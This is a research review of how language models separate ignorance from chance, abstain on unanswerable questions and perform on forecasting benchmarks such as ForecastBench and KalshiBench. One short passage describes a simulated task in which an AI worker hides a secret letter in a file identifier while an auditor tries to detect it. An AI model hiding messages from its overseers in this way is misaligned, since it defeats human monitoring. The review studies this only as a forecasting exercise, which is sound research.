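A model can also score well by reacting to wording. Aggarwal checked for this in three sets of test questions, on cryptocurrency, sport and weather. The word "will" appeared in every unpredictable question and in none of the answerable ones, which asked about data on the panel. A program that declined whenever it saw "will" would have had a perfect score. (Aggarwal later made a set in which the answerable questions are about the future too.)

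KUQ probably has the same weakness. Its answerable questions come from quizzes and reading-comprehension tests and are mostly about settled facts, while its 659 "future unknown" questions are about the future. Matching the two halves by similarity may have made their topics more similar, but it could not add answerable questions about the future if the source datasets had hardly any. A model could therefore identify all the "future unknown" questions by declining every question about the future, and lose almost no accuracy on the answerable questions.

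Other categories also have cues. Amayuelas and colleagues remark that counterfactual questions are the easiest to recognize because they use expressions such as "what if". They also found that 256 training examples were enough to improve the base Llama models, and about 512 were enough for the chat models. So few examples probably taught the models some telltale phrases and a new style of reply rather than which events are predictable. The internal signal that Nguyen and colleagues measured on KUQ may also partly reflect how the questions are worded.

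### Which stock will do best?

KUQ's own example of a future unknown is a good test of these objections: "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"

"What day of the week will Christmas fall on in 10 years?" keeps the telltale phrase but has a definite answer, which is Thursday if the question is asked in December 2026. Asking which stock will do best tomorrow removes the phrase but leaves the uncertainty. Such variants are easy to write, and without them nobody can tell whether a model that abstains on the original question is responding to the stock market or to the words "in 10 years".

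The label also goes out of date. KUQ's instructions for crowd workers use the example of a question about the top performing stock in 2030. From January 2031, that question will be a knowledge gap that a search can fill, but the dataset will still label it "future unknown".

A forecaster can still say something useful about which of thousands of stocks will perform best. The winner will have an extreme gain, and extreme gains are more likely among volatile stocks than steady ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 5,000 stocks and the winner comes from the 1,000 most volatile 90% of the time. Each volatile stock then has a 0.09% chance of coming first, and each of the others 0.0025%. A forecaster who knows this has an expected log score of 7.4 (lower is better), a substantial improvement on the 8.5 expected from giving every stock the same chance. But anyone who names a single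 stock will be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

The sensible reply is to decline to name a stock, explain that even the likeliest candidates have a tiny chance, and say which kinds of company are likelier than others. KUQ's scoring would give full marks to the bare sentence "It is difficult to predict," but might give none to the fuller reply if its wording was too far from the phrases on the scoring list.

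The question about the 2050 Olympics shows the same problem in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues give a reply from Qwen 2.5 32B, stating that the organizers have not chosen a host, as an example of appropriate abstention. The reply is correct, but it means only that the outcome is unsettled. If the present four-year cycle continues, 2050 will be a year for the Winter Games, so a forecaster could rule out most of the world's countries and give past Winter hosts much better than equal odds.

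## Can a model's ignorance be separated from chance?

A language model may give an answer a 50% probability because it lacks a fact or because it is predicting a coin toss. Counting how often the model abstains cannot distinguish these cases, so some researchers look for the difference in its activations, its reaction to hints or how much its answers vary. They developed most of these methods on questions with a single right answer, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* points out that uncertainty about such questions comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. The methods do much worse when several answers are possible, and the main studies did not test them on real future events.

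### A larger model as the reference

In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable*, Ahdritz and colleagues compare small models with larger ones from the same family, such as the versions of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. They assume that the larger model knows more, so that its confidence can stand in for the truth. The method has four steps:

1. Run both models on text that neither saw in training, such as new Wikipedia articles, and record the probabilities each gives for the next token.
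2. Pick out the tokens about which the small model is uncertain. In the main test its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, about the same as for a choice among four to eight equally likely tokens.
3. Label each of these tokens by the large model's entropy. If it is close to zero, the small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic, because a more knowledgeable model could tell what came next. If the large model is uncertain too, the label is "aleatoric-like".
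4. Train a probe to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

In a passage about Robert Oppenheimer, for example, the small model's top three guesses for the first name of his doctoral supervisor, Max Born, were Max, Arnold and Albert. A larger model was much less uncertain, which suggests that the small one was missing a fact.

The simplest probe, a linear one, had an AUC of 0.93 on Wikipedia text and labelled 85% of tokens correctly. The small model's own entropy was almost useless for this task (AUC 0.54), so the probe must have used something else in the activations. A probe trained only on Wikipedia also worked fairly well on computer code (0.79), European Parliament proceedings (0.81) and a question-and-answer site (0.88). It would probably have transferred less well if it had only learned which topics tend to contain facts.

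Ahdritz and colleagues got these figures on an easy version of the task, which left out the tokens on which the large model was moderately uncertain. When they included those tokens, accuracy fell to about 75%. They also balanced the test so that each label applied to half of the tokens, although the large model is rarely confident about tokens on which the small one is uncertain. On text with the natural proportions, a related probe found only 14% of the tokens on which the large model was confident, and it was wrong about 30% of the tokens it picked out. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers miss too much to be practical.

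The larger model is also an imperfect stand-in. The population of a remote village is a fact, but if neither model has learned it, the method labels the uncertainty aleatoric-like. The opposite error occurs when the larger model has memorized a passage that nobody could have predicted. The first error is serious for questions about politics. Two models trained in early 2026 would both be uncertain about when Rachel Reeves left office and when John Healey will leave, so the method would put both questions in the same class. Giving the larger model a search engine would correct the label for Reeves, but if that model were overconfident about Healey, the method would still classify an unforecastable date as knowable.

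### Offering the model an answer

Training a probe requires labels from a larger model, which the developers of the strongest model don't have. Ahdritz and colleagues therefore propose a second method, the in-context learning test, which uses only the model under study. It measures whether the model adopts an answer included in its prompt.

Ahdritz and colleagues use the prompt "Vänern is the largest lake in" as an example. The tester takes the model's most likely completions, puts each completed sentence before the original prompt as if it came from another document, and asks the model for the next word again. The table shows their illustrative probabilities and the entropies calculated from them.

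| Sentence placed before the prompt | Sweden | Norway | Europe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 20% | 1.52 bits |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Sweden. | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Norway. | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.57 bits |
| Vänern is the largest lake in Europe. | 30% | 40% | 30% | 1.57 bits |

The score is the lowest entropy after a hint, here 0.57 bits. A low score suggests that the model treats the prompt as having one answer and would take that answer from a document. With "Sweden has beautiful", a hint of "landscapes" should have less effect, because it doesn't rule out "lakes". The hint doesn't have to be true, since "Norway" reduces the entropy as much as "Sweden" does. So the test can indicate that an answer exists without identifying it.

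To find out whether a model could learn this behaviour at all, the researchers trained a small one, with about 100 million parameters, on artificial questions. Each question consisted of one bit that marked its type and a string of bits that identified it, and the answer was a single bit. The researchers drew the answer to each "epistemic" question at random once and kept it, but drew a new answer to each "aleatoric" question every time it appeared.

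The trained model gave each answer to an unfamiliar question a probability of about 50%, whether the question was epistemic or aleatoric. The researchers then showed it a copy of the question with an answer. The model adopted the supplied answer to epistemic questions, right or wrong, but stayed at about 50% on aleatoric ones. Its responses to the two types therefore differed only after it saw a supplied answer.

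The artificial questions were easy to classify because the first bit identified the type. Real text has no such marker, and the results were weaker. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the test had an AUC of about 0.7, compared with about 0.55 for the model's own entropy. For the 30-billion version, the test's AUC was 0.61. On the Pythia family of models, the test did little better than chance, apparently because those models copy almost anything from the prompt. The test also depended on a special token that marks the boundary between documents. Without that token, the AUC for LLaMA fell from 0.68 to 0.56.

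The method is attractive for questions about the future because it doesn't require outcomes, so a tester could run it on the day a user asks the question. It might work for events that recur with different results. A model trained on thousands of reports of shares rising or falling should have learned that one day's direction hardly determines the next day's, so a hint about one day should barely change its forecast for another.

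Healey's departure from office is different because it will happen only once. A document giving the date would settle the question for any reader who trusted it, just as a document about Vänern would. Like the epistemic questions in the experiment, this one has a single fixed answer, so a model would be sensible to copy the date. But the test would then class the date as knowable, although nobody can know it in December 2026.

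A tester could replace the hint with a forecast, such as "An analyst predicted in December 2026 that Healey would leave in May 2028", and measure how far the model's probabilities moved. A small movement might mean that the model gives little weight to any such forecast, which is the desired signal, or that it gives little weight to this particular analyst. A model as easily swayed by its prompt as Pythia would follow the forecast on any question.

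### Questions with several right answers

The most direct test of methods for measuring a model's ignorance uses questions that also involve chance, or something like it. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) split a model's expected log score into two parts, as Catt does. They call the entropy of the true distribution of answers aleatoric uncertainty, and the penalty for departing from that distribution epistemic uncertainty.

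Calculating the penalty requires the true distribution of answers, so the researchers estimated it for 468 questions from the MAQA dataset and 2,553 from AmbigQA. They searched English Wikipedia for passages linking each question to each correct answer, used a language model to check that the passages supported the answer, and counted those that did. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so each answer gets a probability of roughly a third. For a question asking for a princess in *Frozen*, Elsa gets 67% and Anna 33%. For comparison, they used TriviaQA, a quiz dataset in which each question has one answer, so no chance is involved.

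Tomov and colleagues tested three families of estimators. Consistency methods use the model's answers and their probabilities, assuming that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it. Probes use the model's activations just before it answers. Ensembles compare several models and treat disagreement as ignorance. The table shows how often one method of each kind, applied to Google's Gemma 3 12B, correctly ranked two questions by the size of the penalty. Guessing would give 0.5. Like the in-context test, iterative prompting measures how much suggested answers change the model's own. Tomov and colleagues group it loosely with the consistency methods.

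| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across 30 answers) | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Probe (small neural network) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of Gemma, Llama and Qwen | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across six models and seven methods, scores on MAQA ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. AmbigQA was slightly easier, probably because many of its questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the most evenly spread answers, many methods did worse than guessing and tended to give the highest ignorance ratings to the model's best predictions.

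The problem was worse in larger models. Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, semantic entropy's score rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model's answers vary mainly because it hasn't learned any of the right ones. As a model learns the real distribution of answers, more of the remaining variation comes from the question itself. If the trend continues, variation in answers will be an especially poor sign of ignorance in the most capable models.

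The results depend on treating Wikipedia's counts as the truth, which is questionable here. A model that always answers "heat" makes no mistake, yet the calculation penalizes it by about 1.9 nats for not mentioning fuel and oxygen as often as Wikipedia does. Tomov and colleagues found that counts from two other text collections gave similar results, but all three sets of counts measure how often people write about an answer. In forecasting, however, a wrong distribution is a real error, because a forecaster who always answers "heads" will be wrong on about half of all coin tosses.

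### Why the model's probabilities are not enough

Tomov and colleagues also give a proof that explains why the methods work on quiz questions. If there is only one right answer, the entropy is zero and the penalty is the model's whole log score. If the model gives no answer more than 40%, the right answer has at most 40%, so the penalty is at least 0.92 nats. Widely spread answers therefore guarantee ignorance. A model can also be confidently wrong, so concentrated answers don't guarantee knowledge, but a model with a low average error cannot be confidently wrong very often.

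The guarantee disappears when the true distribution can take any form. Any prediction is perfect under one possible true distribution and very bad under another. For example, a model might give a 3% chance that a minister will resign this month. If the true probability given all available information is 3%, the penalty is zero. If the resignation letter has already leaked, the true probability is close to 100% and the penalty is about 3.5 nats. The model's output is 3% in both cases, so no calculation on that output can distinguish them.

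Ensembles have the same weakness. Suppose three models each assign all their probability to a different component of the fire triangle. They disagree as much as possible, but their average gives each component a probability of one third, which is almost exactly right.

Tomov and colleagues point out that ignorance is hard to separate from chance only when the amount of chance is unknown. If we know that a coin is fair, a 50% forecast of heads shows no ignorance and a 90% forecast shows a lot. Confidence is then a sign of error, whereas in a quiz it is a sign of being right. A method for separating ignorance from chance therefore needs evidence about the question as well as the model's answer. For a political question, that evidence might be a record of how well anyone has forecast similar events.

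Ahdritz and colleagues use probes to look for such evidence in activations. The proof does not rule this out, because it covers only what can be calculated from the model's probabilities. Tomov and colleagues' probes did poorly, but this is not decisive because they had little training data. With 468 questions and three-fold cross-validation, each MAQA probe had only about 312 training examples, while Ahdritz and colleagues could use tokens from large amounts of text. Lack of data is probably not the whole explanation, though, because probes did no better on AmbigQA, which has more than five times as many questions.

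### Abstention follows confidence

Even if a model's activations contain information about chance, the model may not use it when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied that decision in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They gave 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen answer, adjusted to improve calibration. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

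GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its earlier confidence was low. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant material, but much of the variation in abstention remained unexplained.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They calculated the average difference in activations between questions on which it was more and less confident, then added or subtracted that difference during new questions. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. This is strong evidence that the difference they found controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it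 represents confidence, because they defined confident questions as those on which the best answer was much more probable than the abstention option. Adding the difference could therefore reduce abstention without changing the model's confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked each model to rate in words how likely its answer was to be right. The ratings correlated only loosely with the probabilities (about 0.3 to 0.4) and helped predict abstention even after accounting for them. A model therefore has at least two partly separate signals of confidence. But both concern how likely the answer is to be right, so both should be low for a fair coin as well as for a forgotten fact. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, but all 1,000 had one, so the study could not show how the models would treat chance.

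Suppose a model followed GPT-4o's tendency as a strict rule and abstained whenever its confidence was below 77%. The table shows the results for four questions, using illustrative probabilities.

| Question | Confidence in likeliest answer | Result of the rule | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a fair coin land heads? | 50% | Abstain | Give 50% and a flag |
| Did a bill pass yesterday? (The result is online.) | 50% | Abstain | Look up the result |
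| Will a minister with no known troubles leave this month? | 97% | Answer "no" | Give 3% and a flag |
| Will António Guterres leave office this month? | 95% | Answer "yes" | Give 95% without a flag |

The rule treats the coin question like the bill question and the minister question like the Guterres question, but an unforecastability flag should apply only to the coin and minister questions. Moving the threshold would not help, because the model's confidence is lowest on one of those two questions and highest on the other.

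### Events that happen only once

Training or testing a better method requires examples in which ignorance and chance are already separated. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) shows what kind of data would provide them. In its example, a model looks at a large set of X-ray scans and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that doctors would be evenly divided on each, or half may clearly show a bone that needs a cast and half clearly may not, but the model cannot tell which is which.

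With one doctor's verdict per scan, the data look the same whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, because half of the verdicts are "cast" either way. Two independent verdicts per scan reveal the difference, because the doctors disagree about half of the scans if they are ambiguous and none of them if they are clear.

The rate of disagreement also measures the amount of chance. If the true probability for a case is p, two independent outcomes differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Half the average rate of disagreement is therefore the average of p(1 − p), which is the lowest expected Brier score possible for anyone who knows the true probabilities. It is 0.25 for the ambiguous scans and 0 for the clear ones. Any amount by which a calibrated model's score exceeds that minimum comes from ignorance.

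Two verdicts are enough for the Brier score but not for recovering the probabilities, because a pair can only give estimates of 0%, 50% or 100%. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *ProbabilityBench* that with only a few outcomes per case, a method could closely match the observed pattern and still be far from the true distribution of probabilities.

Each month of political events happens only once. If a researcher could run each month twice, the two results would differ in 5.8% of months under a steady 3% risk of resignation, and in 5.1% of months in the earlier example, where an investigation raises the risk from 1% to 21%. With a single run, the researcher sees resignations in 3% of months in both cases. Ahdritz and colleagues note the same limit for health outcomes and call it inherent to the task.

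Pairing similar cases, such as two ministers of the same rank, cannot substitute for repeats, because if the model cannot tell the cases apart, its ignorance will look like chance. In the X-ray example, if someone pairs each clear scan with a different scan that has the same 50% forecast, half of the pairs will disagree, exactly as if every scan were ambiguous.

Simulated events avoid the problem because their designers know the true probabilities. Dai and colleagues built three artificial settings and described each case in a short memo. In one, an AI worker hides a secret letter in a file's identifier half the time, and an auditor has to judge whether it has done so. The auditor knows that the secret letter is one of eight, and one of those eight appears in the place where the worker would hide it. Hiding the secret always produces such a match, while a random letter produces one 8 times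 in 26, so the probability that the worker hid it is 26/34, or 76.5%.

A model that answers 50% in this case has an expected log score of 0.69 nats, of which 0.55 comes from chance and 0.15 from ignorance (the parts add up to 0.69 before rounding). If the auditor learned the exact letter and it still matched, the probability would rise to 96%, and some of what counted as chance would disappear.

Even with such tasks, teaching a model the right probabilities is difficult. In a simulation of peer review, 50 examples of earlier papers and their outcomes reduced the average penalty for Jev, a model built to make decisions, from 0.25 to 0.20 nats. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a general-purpose language model, the same examples raised the penalty from 0.20 to 0.41 nats. Dai and colleagues could measure this harm because they had written the rules that decided which papers to accept. Nobody has such rules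 for a minister's resignation, so a similar decline in a model's political forecasts could easily be mistaken for bad luck.

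## What do forecasting benchmarks show about the limits?

A political event happens only once, so its outcome cannot show whether a model's 50% forecast reflected the model's ignorance or real chance in the event. Forecasting benchmarks offer indirect evidence, because they compare many forecasters on thousands of real questions. If the best people, the best AI systems and the prediction markets all get similar scores, they may have reached the limit of what anyone can forecast, or they may be relying on the same information. Question writers also often leave out questions that look hopeless to forecast.

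### Where AI forecasters stand

The best-known comparison is ForecastBench, which has two kinds of yes/no questions. A program generates dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as share prices and economic indicators. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

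Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the main point. The institute has to extrapolate from the 2024 results because people and recent AI systems answered different questions, and the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

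Metaculus has more recent human forecasts. In its tournaments, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer some of the same questions as the bots, which cannot see the Pros' answers. A team of the best bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the latest gap at 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance. But nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer.

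Bots have also led some open competitions. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, shows a bot leading the summer Metaculus Cup on 20 August, when AI agents held five of the top ten places. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

Conditional questions, such as whether Japan would fight if the United States defended Taiwan, are less well tested. Alexander reports that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions.

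### Competing with the market price

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price with each market question, and that price is already a good forecast. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 entries to see how many improved on it. By 11 August, 442 had done significantly worse than the market. A few of 527 entries will look skilled by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests and found that none had done significantly better.

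Without that correction, two forecasters beat the market on the Brier score, Cassi's system by 0.022 and the median superforecaster by 0.017. Dominus considers them separately because they were already the focus of the dispute over parity. The superforecasters' result covers only 57 questions.

The test compared forecasters with the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt. The newer price was harder to beat, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the older one. Some forecasters may therefore have reliably beaten the price they were shown, although Dominus describes the finding as a failure to beat it.

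Seeing the market price clearly helps weaker systems. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but they would have scored 70.9 by copying the price.

Good Judgment suspects that some leading systems do little more than copy market prices. It points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions and wrote, in explaining one forecast, that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the market price doesn't prove copying, because outside teams don't publish what their systems were shown, and the price used for scoring is newer than the one in ForecastBench's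 prompt.

### A limit, or the same newspapers?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that these events have a high "irreducible error" and that human performance is already close to the limit this sets (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026). Their prediction would look right if AI systems caught up with the best people and then stopped improving.

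But forecasters' scores can also level off because they all have the same information. Suppose they all read the same newspapers and give a minister a 3% chance of resigning this month, when a page of the prime minister's diary would settle the question. They will score no better than newspaper readers can, while anyone who could see the diary would do much better.

Shared errors don't show which explanation is right. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on Polymarket questions and measured how strongly their squared errors correlated across questions. On newer events, the average correlation was 0.62 across all pairs of models and 0.75 among the four Claude models. A shared blind spot could cause such correlations, but so could accurate forecasts, because forecasters who all knew the true probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors. For example,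 if they all correctly gave a minister a 3% chance of resigning each month, they would all have a tiny error in most months and a large one in the month the minister resigned.

Better evidence about the limits comes from changing the forecaster or the information and checking whether scores improve. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same web research on 1,499 questions. GPT-5 Mini had a Brier score of 0.155, GPT-5 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134 (lower is better). Since Gemini 3 Pro did better with the same research, the two GPT-5 models had not reached the limit of what that research could support, and Gemini 3 Pro may not have either.

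### Splitting up the Brier score

A Brier score can improve because a forecaster becomes better calibrated or because they become better at telling questions apart. Only the second requires them to get more out of the evidence. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate the two:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Calculating the parts involves grouping the questions by forecast and comparing each group's average forecast with how often its events happened. For example, if someone forecasts 20 events and 6 happen, the base rate is 30%.

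| Forecast | Questions | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 70% | 10 | 5 | 50% |

- *Reliability* is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies. Here it is half of (0.2 − 0.1)² plus half of (0.7 − 0.5)², or 0.025. Despite the name, lower is better, and perfect calibration gives 0.
- *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the observed frequencies and the base rate. Here it is half of (0.1 − 0.3)² plus half of (0.5 − 0.3)², or 0.04. Higher is better.
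- *Uncertainty* is the Brier score of someone who always forecasts the base rate, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The Brier score is 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.195, slightly better than the 0.21 from always forecasting the base rate. If the forecaster had said 10% and 50% instead, the score would have been 0.17.

Neither the reliability nor the uncertainty component of the Brier score measures the limits of forecasting. A forecaster can correct reliability by adjusting their probabilities without learning anything about the events, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. A perfect forecaster would have a resolution equal to the uncertainty and a Brier score of 0, even though Li and colleagues call the uncertainty irreducible.

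Resolution, the useful part, measures how much the forecaster's numbers could improve on the base rate if they were perfectly calibrated. If it is well above zero on a large set of questions, those questions were forecastable at least to that extent. If it is low, the questions may be unforecastable, or the forecaster may have missed the evidence.

The table applies this to three benchmarks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced the first, KalshiBench, a set of questions from the prediction market Kalshi. That row's components follow from Nel's published counts. The last two rows use questions from Bosse and colleagues.

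| Model and questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Resolution ÷ uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 300 from Kalshi | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.241 | 0.227 | 14% |
| Claude Opus, about 1,500 from Polymarket | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1,499 generated by AI | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.207 | 0.179 | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 1,499 generated by AI | 0.013 | 0.085 | 0.207 | 0.134 | 41% |

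The Gemini models had web research and the Claude models did not, which may explain much of the difference in resolution, but the questions also differed. Small samples also inflate resolution. Randomly sorting 300 questions like Kalshi's into ten groups would produce a resolution of about 0.007, because the groups would differ by chance.

Splitting the Brier score into reliability and resolution can also show where an improvement comes from. Bosse and colleagues had an AI agent break each of 500 questions into smaller ones and research those too. Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Its reliability improved from 0.026 to 0.008, while its resolution worsened from 0.091 to 0.083. The extra research apparently made the forecasts better calibrated but no better at separating events from non-events.

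When Bosse and colleagues kept the research the same and changed the model, resolution improved from 0.067 for GPT-5 Mini to 0.076 for GPT-5 and 0.085 for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that flagged questions as unforecastable because GPT-5 Mini made no progress on them would have been wrong about some of them.

### Which kinds of question are easier?

A fair comparison of Brier scores across subjects must account for their different base rates, and KalshiBench provides enough detail to do this. Its 300 questions resolved in October and November 2025. The table compares Claude Opus 4.5 with a forecaster who knew each category's base rate in the sample.

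| Category | Questions | Share that happened | Base-rate Brier score | Claude's Brier score | Claude's skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 24 | 21% | 0.165 | 0.172 | −0.04 |
| Entertainment | 47 | 36% | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.19 |
| Sports | 83 | 35% | 0.227 | 0.193 | 0.15 |
| Cryptocurrency | 11 | 27% | 0.198 | 0.240 | −0.21 |
| Mentions (whether someone will say certain words) | 19 | 37% | 0.233 | 0.357 | −0.53 |

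Claude's Brier score was lowest on elections, but still slightly worse than the base rate's. Claude showed some skill on entertainment and sports. There were too few questions for the exact values to mean much, and a poor result for one model without web access does not show that a subject is unforecastable. For example, people forecasting the elections could have looked up opinion polls.

The Polymarket study covers more questions, with 3,000 in nine categories, about half of which resolved after 30 June 2025. On this later half, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for the base rate. The larger Qwen model matched the base rate, and the smaller one did worse. Li and colleagues treat the later questions as new to every model, but they list training cutoffs after 30 June for three of the four Claude models, so those three may have seen some of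 the outcomes.

Li and colleagues found that scores differed more between question categories than between Claude models. Three Claude models scored below 0.13 on weather questions, but the paper doesn't give the base rate for each category, so these questions may have been easier to forecast or may just have had more lopsided outcomes. The category rankings also depend on the model. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229.

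Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models on 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories. They asked each question twice, once alone and once with up to ten news excerpts from before the question's creation date. These are GPT-5's Brier scores:

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Politics | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Technology | 0.24 | 0.23 |
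| Entertainment | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Finance | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Sports | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Geopolitics looks easiest, but Karkar and Chopra don't give base rates either. If only 4 of the 25 geopolitical events happened, forecasting 16% every time would have scored 0.13.

The news comparison is more informative because the questions stay the same. News seems to have helped GPT-5 most on sports and made it worse on entertainment. In one example from Karkar and Chopra, a model had to predict whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, it correctly answered "no", but after reading headlines about a likely increase, it switched to "yes". A model can therefore forecast worse with relevant information than without it, so its failure doesn't show that the information was useless.

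### How overconfident are the models?

Nel concludes that all five models on KalshiBench were overconfident. The evidence is clearest for Claude Opus 4.5. When it gave events a chance of 90% or more, its forecasts averaged 95%, but only 70% of those 20 events happened. Its lowest forecasts averaged 5%, but 19% of those 36 events happened.

The other models' results are harder to interpret. The prompt called for a yes/no answer, followed by the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a probability below 50% only once. It was probably reporting confidence in its own answer, so a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance of "yes". This would explain much of its very poor Brier score of 0.433. Three other models seem to have made the same mistake on some questions.

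Nel also infers that extended reasoning harms calibration, but this is doubtful because the evidence comes largely from one model, GPT-5.2. That model still seems overconfident, since its yes/no answers were wrong 28% of the time when it reported more than 90% confidence.

Karkar and Chopra's data show signs of the same problem. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had matched its answers, its Brier score could have been at most 0.34, because each correct answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1.

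This kind of mistake could matter a great deal for a model that is supposed to flag unforecastable questions. Someone who took GPT-5.2's numbers literally would conclude that it did far worse than the base rate on questions where its answers may have contained useful information.

### The questions that benchmarks leave out

Question writers have good reason to avoid coin flips, which can't show who is better at forecasting. But a model learning to recognize unforecastable questions needs such examples.

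Bosse and colleagues published the instructions they gave AI agents for writing and screening questions. The agents had to avoid questions on which a forecaster could do little better than look up a base rate or an existing forecast, such as whether a magnitude 7 earthquake would happen by the end of the year. The instructions also discouraged questions about share prices, because anyone can derive a forecast from the options market.

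A second group of agents rated the questions. Their instructions defined a good question as one on which more research should lead to a different forecast, and two good forecasters could reasonably disagree by at least 20 percentage points. They gave a coin flip as the example of a bad question and a contested election as the example of a good one. Only questions rated "great" passed. The agents started with 14,073 questions and kept 1,499, though some failed because they were ambiguous, hard to resolve or duplicates.

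Karkar and Chopra also filtered heavily, reducing about 10,000 questions to 392. One of their examples of noise was a question titled "Daily coinflip".

This makes benchmarks a poor test of unforecastability flags. If 40% of users' questions are unforecastable but only 3% of a benchmark's are, a model that never flags anything will be right not to flag 97% of the benchmark questions but only 60% of the users' questions. Benchmark scores will also make users' questions look more forecastable than they are.

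The rejected questions could be useful for testing flags. The screening agents judged whether research would help, which is close to the judgement needed to flag a question. Researchers could check those judgements by forecasting the rejected questions before and after more research.

Some benchmarks include questions that leave little room for skill. ForecastBench has questions about share prices, on which most forecasters will do about equally well. Dominus found that half of its market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so most forecasters should do about equally well on those too. Both kinds of question make parity easier to reach. If one forecaster is better by 0.02 on half the questions and equal on the rest, the overall difference is 0.01, which is harder to detect.

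### When forecasters misjudged AI

Forecasters have a much worse record on AI progress than on most subjects. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in early summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

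The 5% forecast may still have been right. If well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance to each of twenty unrelated events, there is a 64% chance that at least one will happen.

The outcome is still evidence against the forecasters, and its strength depends on which forecast theirs is compared with. If a rival had given the event a 50% chance, the outcome would be ten times as likely under the rival's forecast as under theirs. Someone who had thought the 5% forecast ten times as credible as the rival's should now consider them equally credible.

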